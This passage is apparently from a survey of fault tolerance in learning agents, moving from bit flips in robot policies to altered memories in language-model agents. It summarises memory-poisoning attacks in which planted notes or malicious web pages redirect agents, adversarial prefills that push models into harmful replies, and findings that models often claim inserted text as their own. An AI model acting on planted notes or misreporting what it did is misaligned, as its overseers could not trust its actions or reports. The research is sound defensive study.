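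In the simplest version, the memory $c_a$ of action $a$ is a list of $D$ coordinates, each equal to $+1/\sqrt{D}$ or $-1/\sqrt{D}$, so each coordinate can be stored in one bit. A fixed encoder turns the agent's observation $x$ into a vector $\phi(x)$ of length 1. For each action, the agent multiplies $c_a$ and $\phi(x)$ coordinate by coordinate and adds the results. It then chooses the action with the highest total. With 10,000 coordinates, flipping one bit typically changes an action's total by about 0.0002.

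Suppose each stored sign flips independently with probability $p$, which is less than 1/2. Let $\Delta$ be the margin, the gap between the best total and the second best before any damage, and let $|A|$ be the number of actions. Masukawa and colleagues prove that

$$P(\text{the choice changes}) \le 2\,|A|\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{D\,(1-2p)^2\,\Delta^2}{8}\right).$$

With 10,000 coordinates, 10% of the signs flipped, a margin of 0.1 and four actions, the bound comes out as follows:

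1. A sign that flips with probability 0.1 keeps 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 of its value on average. Every total therefore shrinks to 0.8 of its size on average, which leaves the order of the actions unchanged and reduces the margin to 0.08.
2. The choice can change only if some total differs from its average by at least half of that margin, or 0.04.
3. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sums of independent random terms, limits the probability of this to $2e^{-8}$ for each action.
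4. For four actions the limit is $8e^{-8}$, or about 0.27%.

The guarantee weakens quickly with fewer coordinates or a smaller margin. With 5,000 coordinates the limit is 15%, and with a margin of 0.05 it exceeds 100%, so there is no guarantee. The limit also applies to only a single observation. A robot that makes 100 decisions, each with a margin of at least 0.1, has up to a 27% chance of changing at least one of them.

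The proof assumes that flips are independent, which is not always true in real chips. In one of the chips whose errors BERRY used, the faulty cells lined up in columns. The bound also requires an intact encoder. Masukawa and colleagues note that a device can save memory by storing only the seed from which it regenerates the encoder's random numbers. However, a single wrong bit in the seed would normally give the agent a completely different encoder.

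Their experiments do not test the bound directly, because the trained memories held real numbers, which they rounded to between one and eight bits before flipping any bits. On a building-control task, these policies generally lost performance more slowly than neural and linear ones. Even before any damage, though, results depended heavily on the encoder. Policies with two of the encoders earned rewards between −7 and −8 per step, while those with a third earned −40 in one climate and −80 in another.

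### Faults that someone chooses

In the sign-vector example, randomly flipping 10% of the 40,000 stored bits, or 4,000 bits, would almost never change the choice. But an attacker has no reason to flip bits at random. One who could choose the coordinates would need only about 500 flips, if the encoded observation's coordinates are of similar size, because every flip could reduce the preferred action's total.

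*Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* (Slooff, Etim and colleagues, 2026) studied deliberately induced hardware faults in five kinds of Q-learning. Faults during training left wrong values in the agent's memory, and faults after training changed its actions. One of the five, robust Q-learning, plans for the worst case when the environment is uncertain, but this did not protect it from faults in its own calculations.

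They also simulated the long-term effect of inserting single wrong values into a learner that adds up weighted features. Of 91 insertions of ordinary numbers, some as large as $10^{30}$, 68 left the policy optimal, and the agent recovered from the other 23, usually within a few episodes. The remaining 39 insertions were infinite or "not a number" (NaN) values. Thirty of these changed the policy, and the agent failed to recover from 28 of those 30 within 600 episodes.

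In table-based Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.7, each update keeps 30% of the old entry, so even $10^{30}$ falls below 1 after 58 updates if the targets are close to zero. An infinite entry never recovers this way, because 30% of infinity is still infinity. The fixed-point formats in the navigation studies cannot represent infinity, so they avoid this failure, although their largest values can still mislead the agent for a long time.

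Repeated relearning protects an agent only against errors that its arithmetic can reduce. In a simulated traffic-light controller, one infinite value increased the total waiting time 148-fold, even though less than 4% of the controller's table was corrupt.

Slooff and colleagues also tested a learner with three copies of its table and a majority vote. The vote corrected errors in a single copy, including those in the traffic-light tests. It could not detect a wrong reward, because all three copies used the same reward and stored the same error. The program that counted the votes also had no backup.

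### Broken legs and frozen sensors

A robot's body can fail while its memory stays intact. *Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Schoepp, Taghian and colleagues, 2024) compares how two common learning algorithms recover from such failures. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) learns from a small batch of recent experience, then discards it. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) keeps a replay buffer of up to a million experiences and favours policies that vary their actions.

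The main test used the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints that earns reward mostly by moving forwards quickly. After the robot had learned to walk, the experimenters damaged its right rear leg in one of four ways:

- They limited the hip to a range of 10 degrees, down from 60.
- They limited the ankle to a range of 5 degrees, down from 40.
- They removed half of the lower leg.
- They broke the lower leg but left the end attached by a loose joint.

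When the fault occurred, the learner could keep or discard its parameters (the network's weights) and, separately, its stored experience. Each of the four combinations had 30 runs. The table shows the average return (total reward per episode) after 300,000 further steps. Whether PPO kept its small memory made little difference, so the table gives only the results where it did.

| Fault | PPO, parameters kept | PPO, parameters discarded | SAC, both kept | SAC, only parameters kept | SAC, only experience kept | SAC, both discarded |
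|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip limited | 4,159 | 551 | 4,343 | 4,271 | 1,672 | 2,305 |
| Ankle limited | 2,139 | 668 | 2,097 | 2,569 | 153 | 2,197 |
| Leg severed | 2,374 | 657 | 1,751 | 2,312 | 846 | 1,754 |
| Leg broken but attached | 5,464 | 577 | 5,842 | 4,627 | 3,860 | 2,235 |

Keeping PPO's parameters was clearly better at this stage. For SAC, the value of old experience depended on how much the body had changed. A robot whose broken leg was still attached could walk much as before, and its old experience helped. With a limited ankle, a new network that trained partly on old experience did far worse than one that started with nothing. The replay buffer contained a true history, but it described a body the robot no longer had. (When SAC kept its parameters, the buffer made a smaller difference, and for the first three faults the margins of error overlap.)

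SAC recovered faster, but PPO usually ended with a higher return. With the limited ankle, SAC needed the equivalent of 1.2 days of walking to reach a level that took PPO 10.1 days. By the end of training, what a run had kept at the start hardly mattered for PPO but could still matter a great deal for SAC. With the limited hip, SAC runs that had kept only the old experience averaged a return of 1,791, against 5,475 for those that had started from nothing, even though new experience had long since replaced everything in the buffer.

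A second test used a robot arm that had to reach a target. In one version, the elbow moved slightly too far each time, and PPO's old policy still worked well. In the other, the shoulder sensor always reported the same position. After 50,000 steps, PPO's average return was −47 if it kept its old parameters and −20 if it discarded them. The old policy relied on a reading that no longer tracked the shoulder's position, and ordinary learning did not correct this within those 50,000 steps.

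These experiments assume that something else has already detected the fault, because the learner has to know when to discard its parameters or experience. They also provide no way to tell which choice is right before the robot tries it, although the type of fault is a useful guide.

### Earlier robots that adapted to damage

Schoepp and colleagues describe several earlier methods, most of which prepare for damage before it happens. In 2015, Cully and colleagues used a simulator to build a map of many behaviours and how well each should perform. After damage, the real robot tried the most promising behaviour, corrected the map with the result and repeated this until it found a behaviour that was good enough. The robot recovered within minutes, but the method needs a simulator and becomes harder to use when the robot has many parameters to adjust.

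Nagabandi and colleagues (2019) trained a model of a robot's movements under many conditions so that the model could adjust quickly to a new one, such as a crippled leg. Raileanu and colleagues (2020) trained a collection of policies in environments with different physics. Their agent used its first few movements in a new environment to estimate its physics, then chose a matching policy. Both methods depend on how closely the training conditions resemble the eventual damage.

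Schoepp and colleagues report returns 5 to 13 times higher than those of Nagabandi's methods after 300,000 steps. They advise caution because the studies used different faults and experimental set-ups. Their robots also had much longer to learn after the damage, whereas the earlier methods were designed to adjust very quickly.

### Damage that the agent does not foresee

All of these agents respond to damage after it has happened. None of them represents its own memory or body as something its actions could break. The drones avoid walls because of their rewards, and would avoid a harmless wall in the same way if the rewards were the same. Nagabandi's model can learn how a robot moves with a crippled leg, but that is different from predicting which movement will cripple the leg.

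The experiments also gave the agents no opportunity to learn to avoid faults, because no action by an agent made a fault more or less likely. The experimenters decided when bits would flip and which joint would fail, and in BERRY, engineers chose the voltage. Schoepp and colleagues leave "self-hazard scenarios", in which a robot might endanger itself, to future work.

An agent could learn to avoid damage if the damage lowered its reward, as in the whisky test. Suppose the magnetised plate in the warehouse flips a few bits whenever the robot crosses it, and the robot then misses some deliveries. A learner that credits each choice with all the reward that follows could gradually learn to avoid the plate. Basic Q-learning would have more difficulty, because it updates each entry from the next state alone. Unless the robot's input showed that it had crossed the plate, Q-learning would lower the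 entries for the places where the robot missed deliveries, rather than the entry for crossing the plate. And if the flipped bits included that entry, the robot could lose what it had learned about the plate each time it crossed.

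## Altered memories in language-model agents

The warehouse robot could lose its lesson about the magnetised plate because it kept it only in its trained weights. An agent built on a language model can also record its past as text and reread it later. These notes can survive a fault in the network, but people may be able to change them.

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a program that carries out the commands in the model's output to use tools, such as a search engine or a robot's motors, and appends the results to the text.

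### Weights, context and external store

The model's weights hold what it learned in training. Developers first train it to predict a very large body of text, then train it to reply as an assistant. This second stage often starts with example replies, continues with pairs of better and worse replies, and ends with reinforcement learning, in which a program or a person scores the model's attempts at a task and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. The weights reflect these past rewards but contain no list of what the model did.

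A language model's context is the text it is processing, including the user's messages, tool results and the model's own earlier replies. For each context, the model's policy gives a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding program assembles the context before each reply, so anyone who controls that program can rewrite the model's earlier replies. A prefill is text that someone other than the model has put into the model's reply.

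An external store is a set of files or a database outside the model. The agent saves notes there in one session, and a search program copies relevant ones into the context of a later session.

| Where the past is | Who or what can change it | How long a change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developers, anyone else with access to the files, hardware faults | Until someone retrains the model or restores a clean copy |
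| Context | The program that assembles it; users and tools can add to it | Until the session ends |
| External store | The agent, anyone whose text the agent saves, anyone with access to the database | Until someone corrects or deletes the entry |

A defective chip can corrupt a model's weights during training by returning wrong results without warning, a fault called silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found that the loss, the usual measure of prediction error, could stay much the same while the weights drifted from their correct values. The drift may be harmless, since different weights can predict equally well, but a normal loss is poor evidence that a run was free of errors. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, also found brief spikes in the loss and invalid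 numbers that spread through the calculation. In models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights, they limited the damage by detecting suspicious updates and recomputing the latest training step. *TrainSDC* (2026) found that unprotected training broke down when faults corrupted 100,000 numbers. With protection, training converged much as it would have without faults, and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, changed by less than 0.18. When only ten numbers were corrupted, the protection added 1.65% overhead for a Llama model and 6.76% for a Qwen model.

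### False notes in an external store

A false note can misstate a fact about the world or misreport what the agent did. Suppose a language model controls the warehouse robot. The robot can check the note "the right aisle is blocked" by driving to the aisle. If the note "I delivered today's parcels" is false, the robot may leave the parcels where they are, and its camera can't show what it did that morning. It could look for the parcels at the loading bay, but only if it had some reason to doubt the note.

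A false note can get into the store in two main ways. Someone with access can write it there directly, or the agent can save it after reading untrustworthy text. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) cites an earlier experiment of each kind. In AgentPoison, a planted entry took control of an agent's actions. In Zombie Agents, agents that searched the web saved instructions from malicious pages and later retrieved them, which changed the agents' behaviour.

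*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) sorts memory attacks into six classes and introduces a test for them, MPBench, which it applied to two agents. The attacks succeeded 50.46% of the time on average, and more often against agents that wrote to and read from their memory more readily. Existing defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, stopped only some of the attacks. The paper attributes this to differences in how memory attacks appear and how long they last.

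The 50% figure comes from deliberate attacks, so accidental mistakes in a note could mislead an agent at a different rate. The total harm also depends on how often the agent uses the note. A false sentence that misleads the robot half the time causes an average of half an error if it is only in the current context, but ten errors if it is in the external store and the robot retrieves it in 20 sessions.

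An agent could reduce this risk by saving and retrieving less, but it would also lose useful notes. Some systems already select which notes to keep. *When Agents Remember Too Much* describes one, A-MAC, that selects notes only by how useful they are and doesn't address planted ones.

Protecting the memory store against tampering solves only part of the problem. A hash chain can reveal that someone has altered an old entry, but it can't reveal that the agent copied a false claim from a web page when it wrote the entry. A reliable label giving the source of each entry would be more useful here, because the agent could then give less weight to entries from web pages.

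A label would help less if the false note were written as the agent's own report of its actions and carried a forged label to match. The agent would then have to recognise that it never did what the note describes. The closest experiments on this ability alter a model's earlier replies within a single context, not in an external store.

### An inserted word and a changed internal state

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Claude models can tell an inserted reply from their own. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, had announced the results in October 2025 in *Signs of introspection in large language models*. The basic test has three steps:

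1. The experimenter shows the model a sentence and asks which word it thinks about when it reads it.
2. The experimenter inserts a random word, such as "bread", as the model's reply.
3. The experimenter asks whether the model meant to say that word or whether it was an accident.

The models typically answered that "bread" was an accident. This alone is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because "bread" is an obviously odd response to a sentence about a crooked painting, and the models might have been judging only the text.

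Lindsey therefore changed the model's internal state to match the inserted word. He recorded the network's activations when someone asked the model to talk about bread, then subtracted the average activations for a hundred other words. The difference is a list of numbers that represents "bread" inside the network. He added this list to the activations for the original sentence, so the model's record of its earlier processing looked as though it had represented "bread" before it replied.

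With this change, Claude Opus 4.1 disavowed the inserted word less often over a set of 50 sentences and words. It sometimes invented a reason why the word had come to mind. Adding the numbers for an unrelated word served as a control for interference in general. Adding the numbers for "bread" only after the inserted reply did not make the model accept the word more often. The effect was strongest slightly over halfway through the network's layers, and larger in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 than in the other models.

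Lindsey concludes that these models check a reply partly against what they had been about to say. This resembles Orseau and Ring's test for counterfeit memory, in which an agent checks recorded actions against its own policy, though Lindsey doesn't make the comparison. Orseau and Ring's agent recalculates what it would have done, whereas the model appears to use a stored trace of its earlier calculation, which an experimenter can also change.

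### Swapping the stored trace

In a later experiment, *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) changed that trace more directly in an open model, Llama-3.1-70B. For each token it processes, a language model saves intermediate results, called keys and values, and uses them to process later tokens. Asvin G. and Lindsey replaced the saved results for one question with those for another and left the visible text unchanged.

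For example, they asked the model to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and started its answer with "Haggis is". They then asked whether someone had inserted the beginning of the answer. In the five subject areas tested, the model gave the correct verdict a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. When they replaced the saved results for the open question with those for a request to describe haggis, that probability fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth.

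In the reverse change, the model had chosen its own food, but giving it the saved results for the haggis question could make it falsely report an insertion. This worked in all eight areas tested, although the best moment for the swap varied. The first test used areas where short insertions reliably triggered detection, so 0.56 to 0.99 is not a general success rate. The swaps are better evidence of how the check works. They had an effect even after the model had finished its answer, which suggests that it makes the comparison only when asked.

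The models also responded to their own text in a less explicit way. Llama-3.1-70B predicted the next token with more confidence when continuing its own reply than when continuing another model's. The same held for each of the five models that Asvin G. and Lindsey compared. In the OLMo-3 family, which has saved versions from each training stage, this effect was essentially absent before assistant training. Training on example replies produced it in the assistant's role, and training on ranked pairs extended it to other text. Reinforcement learning strengthened the effect but was not necessary for it. The explicit verdict seems to use a different mechanism, because the part of the swap related to surprise and confidence did not affect it.

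An agent with an external store may often be unable to make the comparison, because the saved keys and values normally belong to the session in which the model wrote its reply. If the store contains the complete request and reply, the model can reread both and form a new expectation of what it would have said. If the store contains only a statement such as "I delivered today's parcels", the model has no record of the situation in which it supposedly acted.

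### How often models recognise inserted text

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested recognition on a larger scale in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They wrote 1,527 harmless either-or questions, such as whether a model preferred independent or big-budget games. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way in seven wordings. They then inserted text favouring one option in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer, or as a complete earlier answer. Afterwards, they asked the model whether any of its earlier text came from someone else.

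When the inserted text opposed its usual preference, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised it in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where it was inserted. The model never mistook unaltered text for inserted text. Its best balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on altered and unaltered text, was 67.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. Detection depended heavily on how the question was asked. With the most helpful instructions Wang and colleagues tried, the same model recognised 95% of the insertions into its reasoning. Warning models in advance also raised detection but led to more false alarms.

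A model's own preferences could influence its behaviour even when it didn't recognise the insertion. After a complete false answer was inserted, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference in 28% of cases while still claiming the false answer as its own. In another 4%, it recognised the insertion but followed it anyway. Whether an agent reports a false record may therefore not show whether it will act on that record.

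Wang and colleagues also used longer transcripts, including records of agents fixing software. Here the models seemed to rely on clues that have little to do with authorship:

- Some models were more likely to claim a transcript as their own if the task had succeeded.
- Claude Opus 4.6 disowned almost every software transcript, including most of its own successful ones.
- Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned hidden formatting tags in GPT-5.2's messages as a clue, and removing the tags changed the results.

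Style was another clue. Anthropic's models recognised inserted reasoning much more often when a different model had rephrased it, and less often when the inserted text imitated the model's own answers. These clues would be unreliable for an agent checking its notes, since an accurate summary may be in an unusual format and an inaccurate one may copy the agent's style. The agent would also have to think of checking, and when Wang and colleagues only asked models to continue an altered conversation, the models almost never mentioned the change.

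Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, put Lindsey's question to ten open models with 3 to 70 billion weights. They inserted openings that led the models to give harmful replies, then asked the models whether they had intended those replies. In cases where the insertion changed whether the model refused, the models claimed 25.3% of the altered replies as intended. Qwen3-14B was best at distinguishing altered from unaltered replies, claiming 12.7% of its altered replies and about 87% of its unaltered ones. The models with 3 or 4 billion weights showed little or no ability to distinguish them.

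Some of this apparent recognition was a reaction to harmful content. When the insertions were harmful, the difference between the two claim rates was 22 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and 42 in Qwen3-14B, but it almost disappeared when they were harmless. In two Gemma models, the difference was at least as large with harmless insertions as with harmful ones. A Qwen agent that disowns a dangerous reply might therefore accept a harmless but false record of a delivery.

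The wording of the question also changed the answer. When Nguyen and colleagues asked whether anyone had tampered with the reply, the three larger Qwen models denied it nearly every time, whether or not someone had. Extra training on the question about intention improved the answers of every trained model with 8 to 32 billion weights. But the improvement did not carry over to the question about tampering, and most of the trained models became more likely to continue a harmful opening.

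### Introspection or a reaction to something unusual

Much of the criticism of Lindsey's work concerns another of his experiments, in which he added a concept to the model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions, with no false alarms in 100 trials. The 20% does not measure how often the model recognised inserted replies.

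One simple explanation is that interference makes a model more likely to answer yes to any question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that this fully accounted for the apparent success of the small open models it tested. This explanation may not apply to larger models. When Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer was no, interference did not make it answer yes more often. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced a path through a network from the injected concept to the verdict, which is hard to explain as a general tendency to say yes.

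A model may correctly detect a change but give little information about what changed. According to *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), models can notice that something is unusual but then make up what it was, with "apple" the most common wrong guess in both models tested. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues found more information about the change in a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. Their test is closer to an altered memory because they injected concepts into the model's earlier context. The model initially reported only 0.3% of the injections, but it reported 39.9% after reading a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. It also got better at guessing which of nine concepts they had injected.

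Researchers disagree about whether detecting changes to its own internal states counts as introspection by a model. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models can detect the changes but asks whether they represent their own states or merely react to an irregularity. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting an irregularity can count as introspection if the model's report depends on the internal change and isn't just a direct translation of it into words. For an agent with a damaged memory, how reliably it detects changes matters more than whether this is called introspection. Detecting a change without identifying it could still prompt the agent to check its records, but it wouldn't show which record was false.
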